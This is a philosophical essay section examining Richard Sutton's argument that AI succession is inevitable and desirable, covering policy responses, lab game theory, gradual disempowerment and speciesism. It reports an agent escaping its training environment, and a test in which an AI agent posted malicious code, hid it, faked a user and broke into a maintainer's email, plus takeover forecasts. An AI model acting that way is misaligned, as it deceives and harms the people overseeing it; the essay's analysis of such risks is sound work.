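### Importance without a law

Sutton's defenders can give up the idea of a general sequence and keep much of what matters to them. An event can be very important because of what it leads to, even if nothing like it happens anywhere else. Even if life began only once in the universe, that event led to everything that has ever lived. Similarly, designed minds from Earth could spread through the galaxy and rearrange it, whether or not other planets ever produce any.

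The lack of any sign of other civilisations helps this argument. If the galaxy is empty, whatever leaves the Earth could determine what happens on billions of worlds, whereas machines from one more planet would make little difference in a galaxy full of old civilisations. Machines that took a million years to cross the galaxy would do so in less than a ten-thousandth of its age.

This is the best case for calling the change cosmic, but it depends on things that haven't happened. The machines would have to leave the Earth, survive, and do something on a large scale. They would also have to do it much better than biological humans could, or else the important step would be space travel, with designed minds only helping. Defenders who make this case also give up the sequence of stages, so they can no longer say, as Sutton did in Singapore, that AI is the inevitable next step in the development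 of the universe. If designed minds never leave the Earth, they will be a large change to one planet, as flowering plants were.

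## Is succession inevitable?

Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable doesn't depend on whether the universe has stages. It is about politics, research and power on Earth, and he gave it to Patel in September 2025 in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
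3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AI or to augmented humans is "sort of inevitable", and said the four steps seem "clear and sure to happen".

### What the argument would prove

The conclusion covers augmented humans as well as AI, so the argument could succeed without proving that an age of design is coming. People with memory implants could run the world and still have children in the usual way, and in Sutton's terms replicators would still be in charge.

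Even if the most intelligent things gain power, as Sutton claims in his last step, it doesn't follow that ordinary humans lose it. In a growing economy, one person can get richer without making anyone poorer. But power over the future is harder to share. If AIs want to dam a river and people want to leave it alone, only one side can get its way. Succession requires AIs to have enough power to win most important disagreements.

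Even good steps lose certainty when a conclusion needs all of them. In 2015 Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at about 90%. Suppose that each of the four steps is 90% likely and that they are independent, so that learning that one is true tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all four are true is then:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

An outcome with a 66% chance is likely, but few people would call it inevitable. Sutton would need to be about 97% sure of each step to be 90% sure of the conclusion.

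The steps probably aren't independent. A world that could agree on limits could also agree to stop at human-level AI, so the first and third steps tend to be true or false together. If each of the four steps is 90% likely, the conclusion would be 90% likely if they were always true or false together, and 60% likely if no two could fail together. Dependence can therefore strengthen Sutton's argument, but it can't make the argument more certain than its weakest step.

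The 66% isn't the chance of succession itself, because succession could also happen in a way the argument doesn't cover. For instance, humanity might reach a consensus after all and agree to hand over power.

The claim that succession is inevitable is easiest to defend if "inevitable" means "eventually", because preventing succession would require a ban that holds every year. A worldwide ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 37% chance of lasting one century and a 5% chance of lasting three. The yearly risk might fall as people got used to the ban, or rise as computers got cheaper.

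Predicting that AI succession will happen soon is different from predicting that it will happen at all. Someone could be sure that power will pass to AI within a thousand years and still think people have centuries to prepare, which would give humanity time to become wiser, as Kulveit hopes it will.

The claim that succession will happen whatever anyone does is much stronger, and the four steps don't support it. Most of them are predictions that people will fail to agree, carry on with research, and go past the human level. An outcome can be practically certain and still depend on what people choose to do. Paris will almost certainly have fresh bread tomorrow, but only because bakers will choose to bake it.

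### Restraint without consensus

As Sutton says, nobody runs the world. People have still held back technologies, with mixed results, without agreeing on how to run it.

In 1974, biologists who had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms asked their colleagues to put off some of the riskier experiments. The pause held, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, after which the work resumed. People who want a pause in AI like this example, but it also fits Sutton's view, because the researchers stopped for a while and then founded an industry.

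Many countries forbid doctors to edit an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants would inherit. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and no wave of edited babies followed. The restraint survived because one violation did limited harm, but a restraint on building superintelligence might not survive even one violation.

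The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme into the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and it took more than a decade for the truth to come out.

Governments have done better with nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the air, under water and in space, though France kept testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. A 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests has never come into force, because several countries that must ratify it haven't. Even so, from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have set off a test explosion. This restraint didn't need a consensus, or even a treaty in force. But the older nuclear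 powers already had working bombs, so they gave up fairly little by stopping.

Nuclear tests are also hard to hide, because instruments in other countries record the tremors, while a germ-weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. AI is somewhere in between. Training a leading model takes huge data centres with specialised chips, which governments could count and monitor, but a better learning method could fit in a short document. If Sutton is right that the core of a generally intelligent agent might take five pages of code, a lasting ban would be much harder to enforce once somebody had written them.

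The reward for cheating is also much larger for superintelligence than it was for germ weapons. Generals didn't much like germ weapons, but a country that gave up superintelligence might miss out on cures for diseases, rapid economic growth, and military superiority.

### The moves of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The call had no legal force. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks.

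In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed the move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline helps each side warn the other about an accident, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

Congress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Two days earlier, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

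Newer proposals are stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that were before Congress on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Controlling releases alone wouldn't prevent succession, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

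On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they treat human control as something people can choose to keep, roughly the opposite of Sutton's view. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI says it had already paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

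The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the actual next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. A better model might give it a one-in-six chance, for a perplexity of 6. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and before the stage in which it learns from rewards.

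Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss, mainly because it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

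Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse without weakening their models. If the limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AIs that depart from what people intended. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

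The two rivals disagree here about how to measure, but both say they want limits. They are still far from having any. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for breaking the rules.

Anthropic has also adopted two short delays on its own. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to set speed limits that prevent AI from improving itself without people, but he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

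### Who has to agree

A pause can work without agreement on how the world should be run, but it requires the few organisations able to build superintelligence to prefer holding back as long as the others also hold back. Whether they do depends largely on whether the winner of a race would control what it built.

Imagine two laboratories, and let *p* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first keeps control of it. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 3 to each laboratory, winning and keeping control is worth 4, a rival's winning and keeping control is worth 1, and a superintelligence that nobody controls is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. On average, a laboratory's choice is then worth:

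| | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | *p* |
| Race | 4*p* | 2.5*p* |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on *p*. If *p* is 0.9, racing is better whatever the other laboratory does, so both race and get 2.25 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. If *p* is 0.5, a laboratory does better to hold back if the other holds back (3 against 2) and to race if the other races (1.25 against 0.5). Both holding back and both racing are then stable outcomes, and a laboratory should hold back as long as it thinks the other is less than about 57% likely to race.

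Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks it would be difficult for people to keep control of superintelligence. He says in *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026) that no single current approach has a better than even chance of working. Anyone who agrees has much less reason to want to win the race.

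Christiano also thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He thinks laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms for now, though he admits this view is not widely held. He is concerned that if a laboratory slowed down for safety, someone who had stolen its methods could carry on with them. Unsophisticated intruders recently got into both companies' systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He expects fixing this to take months, perhaps as long as a year.

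Theft and cheaper computing would both increase the number of organisations that have to agree. Agreement among a few builders can therefore delay succession but probably can't prevent it for ever. Lasting prevention would need something closer to the worldwide arrangement that Sutton thinks impossible. But a delay could give governments time to build one, so the first step of his argument is less secure than it looks.

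### Understanding intelligence and surpassing it

AI has already surpassed the best humans in some fields. In November 2026, it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to settle since 1859. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came around April 2024, when laboratories were starting to rely more on reinforcement learning, Sutton's field.

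Christiano, who wants to prevent succession, told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. OpenAI's leaders expect something less dramatic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, they think AI systems working with the company's researchers may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Sutton, who calls succession inevitable, also expects slower progress than Christiano does. His latest forecast for human-level AI was 5 to 20 years.

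None of this progress required researchers to figure out how intelligence works, so Sutton could drop his second step and keep his conclusion. That would strengthen his argument, since three independent steps at 90% each give about 73%. But succession would then no longer imply an age of design, because Sutton defines design by understanding, and humans might hand over to minds that nobody, including the minds themselves, understands.

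Sutton's third step, that researchers will go past the human level, is technically well supported. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither limit. AlphaGo kept improving after it reached the level of the best players. If AI stops near the human level, it will most likely be because people chose to stop there, which is close to what Altman and Brockman propose. When Sutton says "we won't stop", he is predicting that people won't make that choice, so he relies on his first step again.

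### Do the most intelligent gain power?

Human history gives only weak support to this step from intelligence to power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were among the cleverest people alive, but President Truman had the office, the money and the aircraft, so the decision to use it was his. In July 1945, 70 scientists who had worked on the bomb signed a petition asking him not to use it on Japan without first giving the Japanese a chance to surrender on published terms. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

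But differences between people are small compared with differences between species. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, but humans decide whether chimpanzees still have a forest to live in. Hinton says there are few examples in nature of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). One is Toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite that makes rats less afraid of cats, inside which it breeds. But the parasite's methods evolved over a very long time, and people may have only a few years to work out how to control a superintelligence.

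A person alone in a forest with no tools has little power over chimpanzees, despite being more intelligent. Humans became powerful because they also had numbers, tools and knowledge built up over many generations. AIs could have these advantages almost at once, since developers can run millions of copies and train them on much of what humans have written.

An AI can also get leverage over people without a body or a position of authority. Field reports that in a British government test of Anthropic's Claude, an agent posted malicious code on a public website to complete its task. When the software's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a fake user to argue that the change was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. Deceiving people and getting into their accounts helped with this task and would help with many others, even though the agent wasn't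 trying to rule anything.

Even so, the most intelligent thing might make somebody else powerful, just as tanks give power to a general who is much weaker than they are. If a superintelligence reliably did whatever its owner asked, an ordinary human would have the power and succession would not have happened, though the rest of the population might not notice much difference. This outcome would require people to control something cleverer than themselves, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

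In Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AIs pursuing their own goals are in control, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even the president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance of this is about even if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow it down, but thinks the risk would still be very high if they did.

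Christiano forecasts control succession, which he thinks would be terrible, and his reasoning supports Sutton's fourth step better than the history of clever people does. But his figure falls well short of certainty and depends on what people do. He gave the lecture because he thinks the outcome can still change.

### Losing power without a revolt

AIs could also gain power without wanting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition could remove human influence even if AI improves in small steps and no AI ever plots against anyone.

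They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting products. A less obvious part is that businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they can't neglect people completely. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at about 60% of it for over a century.

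If AI can do nearly all the work, companies will need few human workers. A company that insists on human approval for each decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. It will also need years to train another human expert, while the rival can copy an AI one in an afternoon. Labour laws and payroll taxes add to the cost of employing people, and so far few similar rules or taxes apply to AI. Managers who would rather keep their staff therefore lose business to those who replace theirs with AI.

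People wouldn't necessarily become poorer at first. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. AI then raises output to 1,000, while wages stay at 60. Workers can buy as much as before, but their share has dropped from 60% to 6%, and businesses have much less reason to care what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

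Voters could try to stop this, but the problem spreads from the economy to public opinion and government. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, as some oil-rich governments already do, so it has less reason to listen to them.

This account suits Sutton's purposes better than his own fourth step because it doesn't require AIs to be ambitious, or even superintelligent, only cheaper and better than people at most jobs. But as long as people own the AIs, the profits go to people, and the result might be a few very powerful humans. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the work would become too fast, large and complex for owners to oversee, so in practice the AIs would make the decisions. That is plausible for day-to-day business, but it is less obvious that an owner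 who noticed things going badly would be unable to take back control.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while humans slowly lose power. A slow process gives people time to object. Millions of unemployed people who can still vote are a serious political force, and they might well use their votes to object before the economy stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues don't call the outcome inevitable either. They suggest ways to slow or avert it, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

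### When competition makes technology look autonomous

Sutton's argument rests on technological determinism, the much older view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. Critics of this view point out that whenever historians look closely at a particular invention, they find people arguing and making choices, some of them bad.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested that both sides can be right, at different scales. In one town over ten years, people have plenty of choice about which machines to use, but across many countries and centuries they seem to have much less, because of economic and military competition. If a country rejects a useful technology and its rivals adopt it, the rivals become richer and stronger, and the country must copy them or risk defeat. At this larger scale the technology appears to spread by itself, although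 people choose it each time.

Technology seemed optional to the Japanese until they had to compete with other countries. After Japan's civil wars ended in the early 1600s, its rulers let gunmaking dwindle, and for two centuries this did them little harm because they faced few threats at home or from abroad. Japan then built a modern army and navy within a few decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853.

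Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, also argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. They add that the structure of the international system affects how much countries compete, which in turn affects how willing leaders are to speed up adoption.

Dafoe's account gives Sutton a mechanism, but if competition makes succession look inevitable, anything that reduces competition makes it less so. A treaty that the United States and China could each verify would do this, even if they still disagreed about nearly everything else. The treaty would have to last and cover every serious competitor. If it left out a capable rival, it would be like Japan's isolation, which worked only until American warships arrived.

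### How expecting succession can help to cause it

Belief in succession could be self-fulfilling, like a run on a bank. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. They rush to take out their money, and the bank runs out of cash.

In the example of the two laboratories, with an even chance that the winner keeps control, a laboratory should hold back if it thinks its rival is 40% likely to race. If its managers then hear a persuasive talk about why superintelligence is inevitable and raise their estimate to 90%, they should race. Their rival sees them racing and does the same. The talk's prediction has then come true even though the technology hasn't changed.

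Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower version in the economy. A student who expects AI to do all translation within ten years has little reason to spend five of them learning Japanese. If enough students think so, there will be few good human translators, and companies will have to use AI even where they would prefer a person. The same can happen in politics, where few people will spend their evenings campaigning for a law they think won't pass.

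Sutton could still be right, since a self-fulfilling prediction comes true. But belief can't bring about succession if the necessary machines are impossible to build. The effect of belief is probably small for most people and much larger for the few who run the leading laboratories and governments, because their expectations about one another largely decide whether they race.

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people choose. Yet he also calls a pause infeasible. He may be right, especially about China. But Christiano argues that agreement within OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be enough to bring a pause about. If so, a pause is infeasible partly because the people who could agree to it, including Amodei, have not done so.

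## Would succession be good?

Sutton thinks succession is both coming and welcome, but he needs separate support for the second claim. For example, the Sun will swell and scorch the Earth in a few billion years. This is far more certain than succession and will be a major stage in the solar system's history, but nobody considers it good news.

### From "next" to "better"

The philosopher David Hume pointed out this gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In a passage that First Things' *Ought and Is* quotes, he wrote that writers on morality would reason for some time about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly use "ought" in every sentence. He said the change was easy to miss but very important.

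Philosophers disagree about what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from facts alone. Others think he meant that people can't first discover good and evil by reasoning, without feelings of approval and disapproval. Someone who already has those feelings could then reason from facts to moral conclusions. On either reading, Sutton needs to add a premise about value, or a feeling that his audience shares, to his history of the universe.

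The universe's past transitions would not support him if he added that later stages are better than earlier ones. Nobody was better off when dust became stars, because nobody existed. Life produced the first beings for whom anything could go well or badly, so a new stage can make both benefit and harm possible without improving anything.

He could instead add that more intelligence is better. But he follows McCarthy in defining intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, which helps with cruel goals as much as kind ones. He would also have to assume that more intelligent beings have better goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers a very strong version of this assumption, in which morality is objective and any sufficiently intelligent being will try to do what is objectively good.

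Even then, humans might not survive. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, is objectively true. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so it would kill us all and use our atoms. If AIs wouldn't automatically follow the moral truth, their first designers would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Many people would choose humanity even if they believed hedonistic utilitarianism.

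Sutton told Patel that he was trying to be realistic and to ask how people should feel about succession. This suggests the more modest premise that dreading the unavoidable is pointless. That may be good advice, but it only gives people a reason to be calm about succession and doesn't show that succession would be good. A man with an incurable illness can accept it and still be right that it is bad for him.

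### Whether the universe has a point of view

When Sutton calls succession a great transition, he asks people to stop thinking as humans for a moment and take the point of view of the universe. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the phrase earlier, in *Methods of Ethics*, in an argument that starts from ordinary prudence. A sensible person cares as much about her happiness next year as her happiness now, although she may discount future happiness for being uncertain. Her good on the whole is made up of the good in all the moments of her life, and Sidgwick thought that universal good is made up in the same way from the good of all individuals that can feel. He concluded that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.

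The words in brackets suggest that Sidgwick knew he was using a figure of speech. He was describing impartiality between beings that can feel, and he didn't think the universe had wishes. By his standard, a conscious AI would count equally with a person, but the size or novelty of a transition would not count in its favor. Whether succession is good by this standard depends on how well everyone's lives would go.

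Impartial adding can lead to uncomfortable results. Suppose the choice is between 10 billion happy people and a trillion AIs, with a 10% chance that all the AIs would be just as happy and a 90% chance that none would feel anything. The expected total for the AIs is 100 billion happy lives, ten times the total for the people. Impartial adding therefore favours the AIs, even though there is a 90% chance that nobody would ever feel anything again. A defender of Sidgwick can answer that the choice leaves out other options, since people could wait until they know more about whether AIs feel anything, and there might one day be a trillion people too.

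The British philosopher Bernard Williams had a more basic objection. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argues that there is no cosmic standard for measuring human importance. Renaissance writers mostly rated that importance very high, while Bertrand Russell, dwelling on the vastness of space, seems to have rated it very low. Williams thinks both made the same mistake of assuming that such a standard exists. He also cites the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who said he was less impressed than his friends by the size of the universe.

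Sutton wants people to be proud of what they are doing for the universe, and modest because they are one species on one planet. If Williams is right, people may have reasons for pride or modesty, but they can't get them from the universe.

Williams thinks humans are still important from the human point of view. People can give humans special consideration because humans matter more to them, without claiming that humans matter more in an absolute sense. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking what those particular humans are like. Williams describes the idea behind this response as loyalty to one's species, and he thinks it needs no further justification.

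He also attacks the impartial ideal itself. Some utilitarians judge actions by asking what an ideal observer would want who took in all the suffering in the world equally. Williams asks what it would be like to do this for even a few seconds. He thinks it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. I don't think 

this works as it stands, because his observer registers only suffering. Someone who also took in every pleasure might want to keep the planet.

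Williams's objection to Sidgwick in *The point of view of the universe* is harder to answer. He argues that impartiality requires people to separate the theory that justifies their actions from the character that leads them to act. Sidgwick agrees that people should mostly look after those close to them, but on the grounds that this usually does the most good overall. A mother who pulls her own child out of a river first is not thinking about the general good, and most people would think less of her if she were.

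### The charge of speciesism

Critics of species loyalty call it "speciesism", by analogy with racism and sexism. The best-known use of the charge in the AI debate comes from a quarrel between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, and Musk replied that yes, he was "pro-human". The report places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, but Musk's biographer dates it to 2013.

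The philosopher Peter Singer provides the theory behind the charge. He thinks being human is no reason by itself to treat a creature better, and that people should consider each individual's actual characteristics, such as self-awareness, rationality and the capacity to suffer. An AI with these characteristics would qualify for better treatment. According to an essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, some technologists similarly regard silicon and biology as merely different substrates, and think biological consciousness is worth no more than digital consciousness.

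If that is right, digital consciousness is also worth no more than the biological kind. Equal worth is a strong reason not to mistreat conscious AIs, but it doesn't give them a claim to replace anyone, just as the equal worth of newcomers to a town doesn't oblige its residents to move out.

Williams denies that species loyalty works like racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they usually made some further claim, such as a falsehood about the intelligence of the people they were mistreating, whereas people who say "it's a human being" generally don't rely on one. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against several objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu thinks Williams underestimates the similarities with racism and sexism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. He also thinks Williams's argument depends on internalism, the disputed theory that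 a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about.

AI exposes a limit in Williams's defence. He says that the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, since they can't argue back. That reason doesn't apply to AIs, which can. Williams himself imagined intelligent aliens arriving on Earth, and said that anyone who thought it was just a matter of how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. So his essay can justify caring more about humans, but not ignoring an AI that has something to say about its own treatment.

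Alexander tests the charge with a different story about aliens. An advanced fleet is coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, and humans might be able to stop it with a clever trick. The aliens are presumably conscious and have hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would want humans to use the trick. He also thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people.

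One objection is that people's urge to resist invaders makes sense mainly because it deters the next invader, while an AI takeover would happen only once. But deterrence can't be the only reason to resist. A woman alone on an island with a murderer may fight him off even though nobody will ever hear about it.

Alexander bases his answer on the basic rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace people by force. Williams bases his on loyalty to humanity. They agree about the fleet but could disagree about a peaceful ending. In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to real relationships. If people simply stop having children, nobody's rights need be violated, but someone loyal to humanity could still think this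 was a terrible loss and try to prevent it.

### Sutton's reasons, with objections

Sutton has other reasons for welcoming succession, and most of them don't depend on the universe.

He thinks that building minds will finally let people understand their own. That is a real benefit, but people would get it from the science, whoever ended up in power. It could also be short-lived, because an AI that replaced people might not continue the search for self-understanding. Alexander points out that an AI with almost any goal will study physics, because physics is useful, but may have no interest in philosophy.

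Sutton also defends succession on the grounds that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring. Patel's example of the Nazis shows that kinship isn't enough to reassure people even about other humans. Patel added that AIs might quickly gain a great deal of power, and that people don't fully understand them. Sutton can reply that every generation hands the world to people it can't vet. But each generation has to do so because its members die. If people could delay handing power to AIs, they would have a choice that parents don't have.

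Kinship may not be up to us, either. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, treats it as a matter of degree. His idea is that an agent should add up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how much of the agent's own identity each of them carries:

concern = sum of (connectedness × wellbeing)

An egoist gives herself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone 1 and so would accept being replaced by anything that produced slightly more wellbeing. Hendrycks favours something in between. A woman four times as connected to the people around her as to the AIs that might replace them would favour replacing them only if the AIs had more than four times as much wellbeing.

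Hendrycks gives little weight to information that many others carry too. An AI that had learned from human writing would share a person's language and general knowledge, but so would millions of other people and machines. Memories of a life together would count for much more. So on his view, an AI doesn't become family because people decide that it is, or because it has read their books. An unpleasant consequence is that a stranger in a distant country would also count as weakly connected to us, since we share few memories. Hendrycks admits that there may be better measures of connectedness.

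Sutton also says that he is open to change because humanity has a poor record. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. A Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and that the country needed change, but he would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting it. Sutton's best answer would be that if things are bad enough, most changes are improvements. That argument works when things are already close to as bad as they could be, but humanity's situation is not. Billions of people are glad to be alive, and many possible AIs would leave them with nothing.

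Humanity's bad record also counts against its successors, because humans are building them. Williams noticed a similar difficulty for campaigning atheists who blamed religion for humanity's troubles and expected people to do much better without it. Humans invented religion, so if it is as awful as the campaigners think, that is evidence of faults in humans themselves.

Sutton adds that most people have little control over the future anyway. But a tenant with no say over who owns her building can still care whether the new owner plans to demolish it.

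After warning about entitlement, he told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. Patel agreed that parents shouldn't decide that their daughter will run Intel, but he thought they should still raise her to have integrity, and that people could aim for the same with AIs.

This is a good answer, but Patel had also asked for AIs to be steerable, and integrity and steerability can conflict. A person of integrity sometimes refuses to do what others want. Similarly, an AI that refused harmful requests might also refuse a correction that it thought was harmful.

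Sutton worries about imposing values on AI, but designers in his own field, reinforcement learning, can't avoid it. An agent learns to get reward, and someone has to decide what earns it. A designer who doesn't think about the agent's values still gives it some, but with less care. Parents can leave more to chance because children are born with human feelings.

Sutton argues that people who won't share power will have to enslave their superiors, but they could also choose not to create such beings. That wouldn't wrong those beings, just as couples who choose not to have a child don't wrong the child they might have had.

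### The better forest

A different objection to succession takes the form of a parable. A woman is enjoying a walk in the woods when a man tells her he could build a much "forestier" forest, with plastic plants and drones for birds. She says she likes real plants. He asks what exactly she likes about them, and she mentions that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. He promises her more of each and calls her attachment to the real forest backward.

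Few people can list everything they value about a forest, let alone about love or happiness. If a powerful AI maximised the things on somebody's list, it might sacrifice everything the list left out. Maximising an abstraction such as complexity, which some people say they value, would be no better. One standard measure of a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. By that measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, so an AI that maximised it would fill the universe with noise.

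An obvious reply is that the man in the parable lacks imagination. Plastic plants would be worse than the forest, but other replacements could be better. Loggers have cut down 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the American west coast, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut, once common in the east. A new forest could bring back trees of that size, with gardens of soil high in the branches, walkways between them, peaches and walnuts to pick, and no mosquitoes. Someone who would welcome this forest can't object to every replacement on principle.

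The reply is right that "different" doesn't mean "worse". But the woman would still be there to compare the new forest with the old one and complain if she didn't like it, whereas in experiential succession she would be gone too.

Another reply, which echoes Hanson's argument about strange descendants, is that it is arbitrary to call the humans of 10,000 years from now "us" and AIs "them". One could ask people who say this whether they would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and having a robot. They could sensibly answer that they wouldn't at present, because nobody has good reason to think today's robots are conscious. By the same reasoning, feeling equally distant from two civilisations doesn't make them equally good bets, because we have much better evidence that our remote descendants will be conscious than that AIs will.

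A more sympathetic case is someone who has known an AI for decades and finds it kinder and wiser than she is. She might sincerely prefer that it carry on after her instead of a child. Even if people will come to feel this way in fifty years, that isn't enough reason to accept succession now, because the feeling might come from the AI's wisdom or from its skill at making people fond of it. Addicts also keep choosing a drug, but their choice doesn't show that other people should start taking it.

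### What a good succession would need

Whether succession would be good depends on what the successors are like and how they came to power. These factors matter differently in the two kinds of succession.

| | Control succession | Experiential succession |
|---|---|---|
| Are the successors conscious? | Not essential, since people are still there to enjoy their lives | Essential, or nobody is left for whom anything can be good |
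| What do they value? | They have to care about people | Their own lives have to be worth living |
| What happens to living people? | They might live better than now, but on terms they don't set | Violence would be a catastrophe; a slow, voluntary decline is more debatable |
| Can anyone undo it? | Perhaps, if people can still govern and the AIs will let them | No |

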